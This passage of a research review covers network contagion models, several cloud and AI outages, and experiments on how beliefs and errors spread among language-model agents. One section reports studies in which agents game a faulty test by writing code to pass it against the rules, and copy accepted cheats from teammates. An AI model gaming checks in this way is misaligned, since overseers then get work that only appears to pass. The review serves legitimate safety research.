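Hubs no longer protect against random failure in this model. A hub in A may depend on a poorly connected node in B and fail as soon as that node is cut off. If the mean degree stays the same, a network with larger hubs must also have more nodes with few links, which are easy to disconnect. In simulations with a mean degree of four, pairs of networks with more uneven degrees survived fewer random failures.

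The model gives every node exactly one partner and no substitute for it, which is stricter than most real arrangements. An agent that can switch to a second language model does not stop when the first one does. But the two-way dependence is realistic in some settings. If a cloud company used agents to repair its servers, and those agents' models ran on the same servers, a failure could disable both the servers and the agents needed to repair them.

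### Three outages

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, began just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that keeps an up-to-date list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. Three independent copies of a program update the list, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. One copy, running unusually slowly, replaced a new list with an old one. A second copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the one in use, leaving other programs with no address for the database. Running several copies had made it possible for two of them to clash.

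Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours. Overload and faulty health checks caused most of the remaining twelve hours of disruption. The system that starts new virtual machines needs the database to renew its lease on each physical server every few minutes, so many leases ran out during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines. New virtual machines then came into service before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and removed it, which left some applications with too little capacity.

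The outage affected some services far from Virginia. Customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not use one common type of login to run queries in any AWS region, because Redshift looked up user groups through a system in Virginia. The customer support site switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a component that supplied account data sent invalid answers. Heise's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. Virtual machines already running in Virginia stayed healthy throughout.

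A month later, on November 18, a fault at Cloudflare made many websites unreachable. Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) explained that engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates pushed a file used for detecting bots over a limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. This time it sent the oversized file, and software that handles web traffic crashed trying to load it. This was a common shock, since no machine passed the failure to another. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack.

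The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. During the outage, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to their control panels because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool for telling people from bots, which had also failed. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the control panel for another 50 minutes.

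OpenAI reported that its outage of July 23, 2026 began at 7:44 am Pacific time, when an infrastructure provider's maintenance system extended routine work to more network devices than intended. This removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region, and requests between OpenAI's services failed or timed out. ChatGPT, Codex and the programming interface returned errors, as did searches of uploaded files and checks on images. OpenAI moved traffic out of the region, and services first recovered at 11:16. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a service with traffic, then switched on in additional regions and discarded OpenAI's traffic. Services fully recovered at 2:26 pm, nearly seven hours after the first errors. They had turned out to depend on a security measure that played no part in the original fault. OpenAI does not explain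 what set it off, though a surge of returning traffic is one possibility.

In each of the three outages, an automatic system did something wrong and other systems acted on the result. None began with a hub simply disappearing, as in the model by Albert and colleagues, and all three are closer to the account by Doyle and colleagues. Several of the mechanisms involved, including the duplicate programs, health checks, rapid file updates and attack protection, existed to make the service more reliable or secure, as we would expect from highly optimised tolerance.

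Overload mattered most during recovery. Motter and Lai's model cannot show this, because nodes that fail in it never return. At AWS and Cloudflare, work that had piled up during the outage caused new failures after engineers fixed the original fault. An operator could reduce this risk by letting traffic back gradually, as AWS did when it limited requests. The reports contain fewer signs of two-way dependence. AWS engineers had to restore some of their internal tools before they could make further repairs, but none of the reports describes the sudden, complete collapse that Buldyrev and colleagues predicted. The reports are companies' own accounts of unusually serious failures, so they show how such failures develop but provide very little evidence about how often a fault stays small.

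### Do users who switch overload a rival?

If one AI provider fails, its users may move to another and overload it. A large provider's failure could seriously threaten a small one. If a provider with 60% of all traffic goes down and half of that traffic moves to a rival that normally handles 15%, the rival's load would triple. Agents could cause a more sudden surge than people do, because software can switch to a backup model within seconds.

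There appears to be no good public evidence that the loss of one AI service has overloaded others. The most suggestive case is from September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) called this unusual. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) raised the possibility that traffic had moved from one service to the next, but offered no data. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI instead blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Xinhua gave no cause for a second, later period of errors at ChatGPT, so traffic from the other services could have contributed to it.

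A shared dependency is another possible explanation for part of the overlap. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, had reported in June that Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, a data centre also in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause. If Claude depended on the same site as Grok, a company that kept one as a backup for the other would have had less protection than it thought. Minute-by-minute request counts from each provider could separate the two explanations, because switching would raise requests at the second service before its errors began.

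## Threshold models: when change needs several contacts

In percolation models, one contact can be enough to change a node, but people often need several. A worker may ignore the first colleague who walks out, then join the strike once half the office has gone. Threshold models give each node its own threshold for how many of its contacts must change before it does. This is different from the percolation threshold, which is a property of the whole network.

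### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

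If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably blame the first riot on a crowd of radicals and the second on one troublemaker, even though the crowds' average thresholds differ by only 0.01.

Granovetter put this in an equation. Let r(t) be the fraction of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) the fraction of people whose threshold is x or less. Then

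r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of a crowd is rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting at the next step. If r is the share rioting now and F(r) is the share with thresholds of r or less, the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. A small change in F can move that point a long way. Granovetter took a crowd of 100 people and drew their thresholds from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 people. With a standard deviation just below 12.2, about six people rioted, and just above it, nearly all 100 did.

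Who happens to turn up can matter as much. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%. Granovetter calculated that 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would contain one starter but nobody willing to follow. About half of the crowds would produce one rioter at most, while others from the same city could produce a large riot.

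This extreme sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people occasionally act too early or hold back too long. At one setting, where such errors occurred about 3% of the time on average, most of the unpredictability disappeared because somebody acting early could fill a gap in the sequence. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so this version may suit AI agents better than the original.

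### Watts's cascade window

Everyone in Granovetter's basic model sees everyone else. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, gave each node a limited set of contacts. A node changes, permanently, once the fraction of its contacts that have changed reaches its threshold θ. A cascade then develops as follows:

1. One node changes, in a large random network with few short loops.
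2. Each of its neighbours now has exactly one changed contact. A neighbour with k contacts changes only if 1/k is at least θ. Watts calls such nodes "vulnerable". If θ = 0.18, one contact in five (20%) is enough and one in six (about 17%) is not, so the vulnerable nodes are those of degree 5 or less.
3. Each vulnerable neighbour that changes can pass the change along its k − 1 other links. A neighbour that is not vulnerable blocks the change for the time being.
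4. If the vulnerable nodes form a giant component, the change can reach a fixed fraction of the whole network.
5. Many of the remaining nodes then have several changed contacts, so they change too. In Watts's simulations, cascades that got this far usually took over almost the entire connected network.

As in percolation, a giant component requires a mean excess degree, κ, above one. For step 4, only the vulnerable nodes count towards κ, so a large cascade can start from one node if

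Σ k(k − 1)p_k / ⟨k⟩ > 1

where the sum covers only the vulnerable degrees, from 1 up to 1/θ.

The table applies this to networks with Poisson degrees and θ = 0.18.

| Mean degree | Nodes with five contacts or fewer | Onward links per link, through vulnerable nodes | Large cascade from one node? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 | Yes |
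| 6 | 45% | 0.91 | No |
| 8 | 19% | 0.34 | No |

Large cascades are possible only when the mean degree is between about 1 and 5.8. Below this range, one contact could tip almost any node, but the network is split into small separate pieces. Above it, the network is well connected, but most nodes have so many contacts that a single one makes little difference. The formula describes an infinitely large network, but in finite simulations Watts still saw an occasional large cascade slightly above a mean degree of 6.

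Near the lower edge of the window, cascades come in all sizes, as they do at the percolation threshold. Near the upper edge, almost all of them stop after a few nodes, but a rare one spreads through the whole network. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 6.14, and one cascade spread through the network while the rest stayed small. An operator of a system near the upper edge would see no medium-sized incidents to warn of a large one.

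Under this rule, unlike in percolation, hubs can block a cascade in its early stages. In the uneven network of the earlier pair with a mean degree of 3.8, a hub of degree 20 changes only after four of its contacts have. The sum is 0.47 for this network and 1.80 for the Poisson network. The uneven network had the lower percolation threshold, but here it is the only one of the two that resists a small shock.

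Watts found more generally that uneven degrees make a network safer against random shocks, while uneven thresholds make it more vulnerable. A node with a low threshold can have many contacts and so spread a change widely, which a node that is vulnerable because it has few contacts cannot do. Hubs are still dangerous as starting points, since near the edges of the window a node's chance of setting off a large cascade is roughly proportional to its degree.

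Economists have adapted Watts's condition to banks, where a bank's capital determines how many failed debtors it can survive.

### How many nodes must change first

A network that no single node can tip may still give way to a larger initial group. Gleeson and Cahalane, in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007), worked out how the final size of a cascade depends on the size of that group. Let s be the fraction of nodes that change at the start. Let u be the probability that the node at the end of a randomly chosen link has changed, ignoring any influence that came back along the same link. Then

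u = s + (1 − s) Σ_k (k·p_k/⟨k⟩) Σ_m C(k − 1, m) u^m (1 − u)^(k−1−m) F(m/k)

where m runs from 0 to k − 1. The node may have been in the initial group, which has probability s. Otherwise it has degree k with the usual probability. The term with C(k − 1, m), the number of ways to choose m contacts from k − 1, is the chance that exactly m of its other contacts have changed. F(m/k) is the chance that m changed contacts out of k are enough. Since u appears on both sides, an analyst starts with u = s, calculates the right-hand side, puts the answer back in, and repeats until u stops rising. For nodes with very many contacts, m/k is almost exactly u, so with s = 0 the equation turns into Granovetter's F(r) = r.

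The equation can produce a sharp tipping point. In a very large Poisson network with a mean degree of 8 and θ = 0.18, one node cannot start a large cascade. If the change starts in 0.6% of nodes, chosen at random, it spreads to only about 2% of the network, but if it starts in 0.7%, it spreads to almost all of it.

Simulations show the same abruptness. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports tests on networks of 4,500 nodes with a mean degree of 11.5, where a single changed contact could tip only nodes with four or fewer contacts. About 215 starting nodes, nearly 5% of the network, set off a network-wide cascade in roughly a fifth of trials. Going from too few starting nodes to enough typically required increasing their number by no more than about 10%. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* states more generally that large cascades occur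 at any threshold if enough nodes change at the start.

A common shock could create such a group. For example, a faulty update that changed the behaviour of 1% of agents at once could start a cascade in a dense network where no single agent's error would have done so.

### Complex contagion and wide bridges

Watts's cascades begin among nodes that one contact can tip, so the early spread needs no reinforcement. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, studied complex contagions, which they define as requiring contact with at least two separate sources. Hearing a rumour five times from one colleague therefore counts only once.

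They suggested several reasons why people might need more than one source. Some actions, such as striking, pay off only if others take part. A surprising story is more credible when it comes from different people. An unusual choice looks more acceptable once friends have made it. Excitement can also build in a group. Credibility seems the most relevant to AI agents that check one another's answers, but an agent might count three teammates as three sources when all three had copied the same file.

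A complex contagion needs several sources, so a single long tie, which connects otherwise distant parts of a network, cannot carry it to a new region by itself. The person at the far end sees only one contact who has changed. One long tie is enough to carry a disease or a piece of news, and sociologists had long thought that such ties help everything to spread.

A complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several links between two neighbourhoods that together provide enough reinforcement. In a simple example, nodes form a ring, each node is linked to the two nearest nodes on either side, and a node changes once two of its contacts have. If nodes 1 and 2 have changed, node 3 changes too because it is linked to both. Node 4 is linked to nodes 2 and 3, so it changes next, and the change travels around the ring.

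A shortcut to the far side of the ring needs at least three links. Two must end at the same distant node to change it, and a third must end at one of that node's neighbours, which then has two changed contacts. More generally, if a node needs *a* changed contacts, the shortcut needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, which is 6 for *a* = 3 and 10 for *a* = 4. Randomly placed links rarely form such a shortcut.

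Rewiring can also destroy existing bridges. Centola and Macy simulated a grid of 40,000 nodes with eight neighbours each and replaced a growing share of the local links with random ones. When a node needed two changed contacts before it would change, moderate rewiring sped up the contagion, but the contagion could no longer spread once about 10% of links were random. When a node needed three, the contagion failed at about 3%. Every run reached either at least 99% of nodes or fewer than 1%. In a clustered network with power-law degrees, where many nodes had few links to spare, randomly rewiring about 0.1% of links almost entirely stopped a contagion that needed two contacts.

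Short loops provide the repeated contacts that help a complex contagion spread, whereas in percolation they only add redundant routes. A tightly linked team of agents could therefore limit the spread of a planted instruction that works on first contact, yet be the most likely place for a shared mistake to take hold if agents adopt it only after several contacts. The effect of clustering is not always as clear under Watts's rule, where some nodes need one contact and others need several. Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, derived a criterion for whether more clustering increases or decreases the average cascade size.

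Wide bridges can span long geographical distances. *Complex contagions* (2022) gives the example of Facebook, where large groups of peers can reinforce one another even when they are far apart.

### Centola's experiment

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested these ideas on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and could not choose or contact them. The behaviour studied was signing up for an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment could find. Whenever someone joined, the system emailed their buddies an invitation to join.

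Centola built six pairs of networks, with 98, 128 or 144 nodes in each network. In one network of each pair, a person's buddies were often buddies with one another. In the other, he rewired the links at random, which removed most of this overlap but kept everyone's number of buddies the same. He assigned people to the two networks at random, started the spread in each from a single node, and watched for three weeks.

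The forum reached an average of 53.77% of the clustered networks and 38.26% of the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second email from a different buddy than after only one. A third email had a smaller effect, and further ones had no significant effect, though few people received that many. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one email ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

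Random assignment makes this good evidence that clustering itself helped the behaviour spread. It is weaker evidence for strict thresholds. The behaviour started with one person in each network, so if everyone else had needed two sources, nobody would have joined. Some people must have signed up after one email, and enough did for the forum to reach over a third of the people in the random networks. Signing up was also easy and free of risk. Centola expected clustering to matter more for harder changes, such as starting a diet, but the experiment did not test that.

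### When long ties help after all

Long ties can regain their advantage if people sometimes change after one contact. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, replaced half of the ring's local links with random ones but kept each node linked to its immediate neighbours. A contagion that strictly needs two contacts cannot spread through this whole network. They then gave any node with just one changed contact a small probability, ε, of changing at each step.

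At first the change spreads slowly along the ring through these rare events, forming a continuous run of changed nodes. Each node in the run has some long ties. When the run is short, those ties almost always end at different nodes. In a network of n nodes, once the run reaches roughly √n nodes, two of its ties are likely to end at the same distant node, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small crowd are likely to share a birthday. That distant node then changes with full reinforcement, and a new run can start there.

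Eckles and colleagues proved that, for large n, change spreads faster on the rewired ring than on the original if ε is well above 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million nodes. Suppose ε is 1%, so that a run gains a node at one end or the other about every 50 steps. It would reach 1,000 nodes after about 50,000 steps, and long ties would then begin to speed up the spread. The original ring would take at least 250,000 steps to change completely. If nodes need more contacts, ε must be larger. For a threshold of three contacts, it must be well above n^(−1/3), which is 1% for a million nodes.

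Centola and Macy had also tested random errors and found that rewiring still blocked the spread. Their nodes reconsidered at every step, so a node that had changed below its threshold would probably soon change back. Long ties help the spread in the later model because a node that has changed seldom reverts. An agent that stores an accepted claim in its memory would resemble a node in the later model, whereas an agent that starts afresh on each task might be closer to one in Centola and Macy's.

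The comparison also depends on whether long ties replace local links or add to them. Eckles and colleagues showed that adding random links speeds up even a strict two-contact contagion if the local links stay in place. In simulations on hundreds of real social networks, adding random links sped up the spread more than adding links between people with a shared contact. But Centola and Macy had pointed out that when the threshold is a fraction of a node's contacts, extra links can slow a complex contagion because they expose nodes to more contacts that have not changed.

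The evidence on people favours threshold models that allow some adoption below the threshold. Eckles and colleagues noted that in earlier studies, including those presented as support for complex contagion, many people adopted a behaviour after contact with one adopter, and a further adopter raised the rate less than fivefold. Long ties therefore do little to block a behaviour that needs reinforcement, unless the chance of changing without reinforcement is extremely small or changes are easy to reverse.

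### Bridges that work in one direction

Even when every link runs both ways, a complex contagion may be able to cross a bridge in only one direction. Suppose there are two teams of agents, A and B, and everyone reads the messages of everyone else on their team. Each agent adopts a claim once two of its contacts have. Three agents in team A also exchange messages with team B, two of them with the same agent and the third with a different one.

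If all of team A adopts the claim, the agent in B with two contacts in A adopts it. The other agent in B with a contact in A now has that contact and a teammate who have adopted the claim, so it adopts the claim too, and the rest of team B soon does the same. If team B adopts the claim first, it doesn't spread to team A, because the three agents in A who have contacts in B have only one each.

*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) found that such one-way routes are the norm. The study simulated contagions from many starting groups on artificial and real social networks and measured which links and nodes contributed most to the spread. The more contacts a node needed before changing, the more one-sided the routes became. Long ties that could carry a complex contagion carried it mostly in one direction, and the longest ties were the most one-sided. The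 pattern persisted when some nodes could change below their thresholds.

Contagions that needed little reinforcement also tended to spread from well-connected nodes to poorly connected ones, while those that needed more tended to spread the other way. One likely reason is that a node with many contacts has more chances of finding, say, three that have changed, while a node with only two contacts can never do so. In Watts's model, hubs resist change because thresholds are fractions, so each contact that has not changed counts against changing. Whether hubs in an agent population would block a mistaken belief or adopt it therefore depends on whether agents respond to the number or the fraction of contacts that hold it, which researchers can measure by experiment.

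## Contagion measured among language-model agents

An agent's response function is the probability that it adopts something, given how many of its contacts already have. For people, researchers usually have to infer this from incomplete records of who saw what. With a language model, they can repeat the same prompt hundreds of times, change only the number of contacts who have already adopted, and count how often the model adopts.

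### Fraction or number

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how often agents reshare a political post. They prompted Mistral 7B, a small open model, to act as a social media user trying to maximise engagement. Each prompt included the text of the post and the number of peers, m out of the k the user followed, who supported it. The model answered yes or no to resharing the post. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

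The answers fit neither of the usual threshold rules, which set the threshold at a fixed fraction or a fixed number of contacts. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared at most 1% of the time, while an agent with the same fraction, 20 out of 100, shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The number of sharing contacts needed also varied. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had (about 30%), while an agent with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18 (about 10%).

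A hub in such a population needs a larger number of its contacts to share before it does than an ordinary agent needs, but a smaller fraction of its contacts. It would therefore resist a cascade less than a hub in Watts's model, where every node needs the same fraction.

### From one agent's answers to a whole cascade

Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents and queried the model for every decision. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. Each of the others decided whether to share it each time one of its contacts did, with no memory of its earlier answers. Agents could not undo a share.

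These repeated decisions add up. If f(m, k) is the chance of sharing at a single decision, the chance that an agent has shared by the time m of its k contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

An agent with a 20% chance of sharing a post at its first decision and a 40% chance at its second has a 52% chance of sharing it by the second decision. Baumann and Starnini used this cumulative probability, F, in Gleeson and Cahalane's equation in place of an assumed threshold, so they could calculate the size of a cascade without more queries. The table shows the calculated number of agents that must share a post at the start for it to reach half of the network. The uneven network has a few large hubs and a mean degree of about 6.

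| Post | Chance of sharing when 1 of 3 contacts has | Start needed, Poisson network, mean degree 2 | Start needed, Poisson network, mean degree 5 | Start needed, uneven network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
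| "Migration must be stopped." | 2% | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The full simulations came close to these predictions. The posts needed starting groups of 5.9% to 20.6% on the Poisson network with a mean degree of 5, and 5.6% to 14.7% on the uneven network. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that some agreement was to be expected, because the agents had no information except the post, m and k.

Their more useful result is that the prediction fails badly when the measurement leaves out k, the number of contacts an agent has. They averaged agents' responses across all the degrees in a network into one curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts sharing the post. On the uneven network, this curve predicted that a starting group of 1% or less would be enough for any of the four posts. Only 11% of agents had ten or more contacts, but their degrees made up 94% of the average, and agents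 with many contacts respond to smaller fractions. Weighting each degree by how common it was reduced the typical error but did not remove it.

The averaged curve can also underestimate spread. On the sparsest network, it gave an agent a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when one of its three contacts had shared it. The measured chance was 82%, so the curve missed a cascade that reached most of the network. An analyst could not apply the same correction to every post, because the direction of the error depended on the post.

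Earlier work had measured responses in a single group where everyone sees everyone else. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) had found that the majority's influence weakens as such a group grows. To test this approach, Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post took over every network from a starting group of 0.5% when they treated that response as depending on the fraction of contacts, but the posts hardly spread when they treated it as depending on the number.

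For three of the posts, the results support complex contagion with thresholds that vary between agents and rise with the number of contacts. The gun post came close to simple contagion among agents with few contacts, since one contact was usually enough. These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts, and Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording a post would change the response. The formula for F treats each decision as independent, so it would not hold for agents that remember their earlier decisions.

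### Plausible claims and clustered networks

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) studied whether agents accept a claim as true. They gave Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-3B agents statements about the next day's temperature in Boston and told each agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the statement. Acceptance followed an S-shaped curve. It changed little with the first few accepting peers, rose steeply as more accepted, and then levelled off.

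The number of peers needed to persuade a model depended on the claim and its source. Mistral had an even chance of accepting a temperature of 22°C after about two peers had accepted it, but this took five peers for 35°C and ten for 45°C. For a plausible temperature, Qwen needed three peers if they were professional meteorologists and more than nine if they were known for spreading rumours. When instructed to be highly sceptical, Qwen ignored all ten peers.

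With a response of this kind, a claim should spread further in clustered networks than in random ones, as in Centola's experiment with people. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this with 30 Qwen agents that had an average of six neighbours each. At the start, 12% of the agents believed the claim. Over 100 runs on each kind of network, it reached an average of 67% of the agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. With Mistral the figures were 83% and 65%, and with Qwen and a claim about commuting times they were 62% and 48%. Banerjee and Moghaddas chose claims of borderline plausibility because a very plausible claim spreads widely in both kinds of network and a very implausible one in neither.

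The prompt may have produced much of this complex contagion. It described each agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers accept it, which comes close to writing a threshold into the instructions. The simulation also rescaled each agent's count of believing neighbours to a number out of ten, so it treated an agent with one believing neighbour out of six like one with about two believing peers out of ten. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that agents can respond differently in those two situations. The rescaling probably doesn't undermine the comparison between clustered and random networks, since the average number of neighbours was the same in both, but it may have distorted the cascade sizes.

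The advantage of clustering might also disappear in a larger population, because the condition that Eckles and colleagues found for long ties to outperform clustering is much harder to meet in a small network. With 30 nodes and a contagion that otherwise needs two contacts, the chance of adopting after only one contact would have to be well above 18%.

### One error in a small team

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a single error spreads through a team whose members reuse one another's messages. They assumed simple contagion. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error at round t. Then

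s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability δ, perhaps because it checks a source. Each affected agent that it reads has an independent chance β of passing the error on.

While few agents are affected, their number is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round, where A is the adjacency matrix and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, called λ in the discussion of percolation. The error should therefore spread when βρ(A) exceeds δ. This condition differs from the percolation threshold because an affected agent can pass on the error in every round until the agent drops it.

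Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to teams of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials per layout. They tracked a random codeword and counted an agent as affected once the codeword appeared in its output. The values of ρ(A) in the table follow from the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(A) | Share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
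| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links running both ways | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0 to 1.7 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

Xie and colleagues also proposed the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a measure of risk, but it becomes meaningless when δ is close to zero. For the star, δ is zero and the ratio is undefined. When everyone reads everyone, the ratio is 59, and lowering δ from 0.025 to 0.005 would raise it to 296, although the codeword would spread almost identically over five rounds. They therefore rely on whether βρ(A) exceeds δ. An operator learns little from that comparison when δ is zero, because any team with a loop in its links then passes the test for growth, however small β is.

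The condition also fails for the one-way chain, but for a different reason. The chain's ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts that an error will fade, yet the codeword reached 92% of agents. The eigenvalue describes growth along routes that can continue indefinitely, and every route in a chain ends. In a team of five, an error needs only four steps to reach everybody. Many agent systems are pipelines, where errors can spread widely even when βρ(A) is low.

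The good fit of the curves is weak evidence for simple contagion. Each fit used two adjustable parameters to match only four points, and Xie and colleagues did not compare the model with a threshold rule. If β measured only how readily an agent picks up an error from one source, it should be similar across layouts, but it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. An agent may also copy a codeword without being persuaded of anything.

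A separate test used a more realistic error, an outdated notice about a data source. It reached every agent in five of six popular frameworks for building agent teams, including some with a reviewer, and about 89% in the sixth. Where a coordinator passed messages between workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached about 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in another.

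### Cheating learned from teammates

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on much stronger models, with designs fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time when it could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

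For the network experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents with six neighbours each. In each network, one scripted agent cheated every round and 64 scripted agents submitted honest code. The other 191 were live agents, which saw their neighbours' code from the previous round without any label showing whether it had passed. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% of live agents in the first round after the scripted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%.

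The scripted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating. Its six neighbours made up at most 3% of the live agents in its network, so most of the first 11% to cheat had not seen anyone else do it. In a further experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the test, but none did when the record was empty. The cheating therefore began in many places at once, apparently because of a difficulty that all the agents shared, and then spread between neighbours.

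The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the influence of neighbours, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its neighbours too. Each network still had its scripted cheater on the second problem, but no other agent cheated in 3,055 submissions.

Better evidence on the response function comes from an experiment in which Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

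| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing one example of cheating caused most of the increase in cheating, which is closer to simple than to complex contagion. Further examples had even less effect than simple contagion predicts. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the first example roughly halved the share of agents that stayed honest, from 83% to 42%. If each of the next two had halved it again, 89% of agents would have cheated, but only 68% did. This may be because agents learn how to pass the test from the first example and learn nothing new from later ones.

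If one contact is usually enough to pass on cheating, clustering should not help it spread. Vaid did find that cheating reached more agents in random networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%). This is the reverse of Banerjee and Moghaddas's result, but Vaid had too few networks to be confident of the difference.

The label on a cheat also affected whether agents copied it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Responses varied more between models than between labels. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a population that included it would contain nodes that block this contagion.

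Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) found a much weaker influence in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* They placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated, 66.2% of agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing. An honest announcement lowered the figure to 55.7%. Many of these agents would have cheated anyway, and some models never did, which left little room for a teammate to change the result. The agents also had different tasks and saw no code that they could copy. Vaid similarly found that a cheater's chat message supporting its own cheat made no difference, so agents may pick up a working method more easily than they follow a bad example.

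### Whether an agreed belief lasts

Banerjee and Moghaddas also tested whether agents keep a belief after the pressure to hold it ends. They told each agent that it already believed a claim and how many of its ten peers still accepted it, and asked whether it would maintain or abandon the belief. In networks of 30 agents, they then raised the share of permanent believers from zero to 40% and lowered it back to zero.

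A claim needed many permanent believers before it took over, but once it had, everyone kept believing it even after the last permanent believer had gone. This difference between increasing and decreasing the number of permanent believers was largest for implausible claims. On a graph of all believers against permanent believers, the area between the two paths was 0.252 for a claimed temperature of 45°C and 0.067 for 22°C, out of a possible 0.4.

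The paper concludes that a false consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, but its experiment did not include an attempt to remove one. Once all the agents agreed, each learned that all ten of its peers still accepted the claim, and nobody gave it a reason to doubt. The experiment shows that a consensus can last without its original supporters. A thermometer reading or a correction from the agents' owner might still have ended the consensus.

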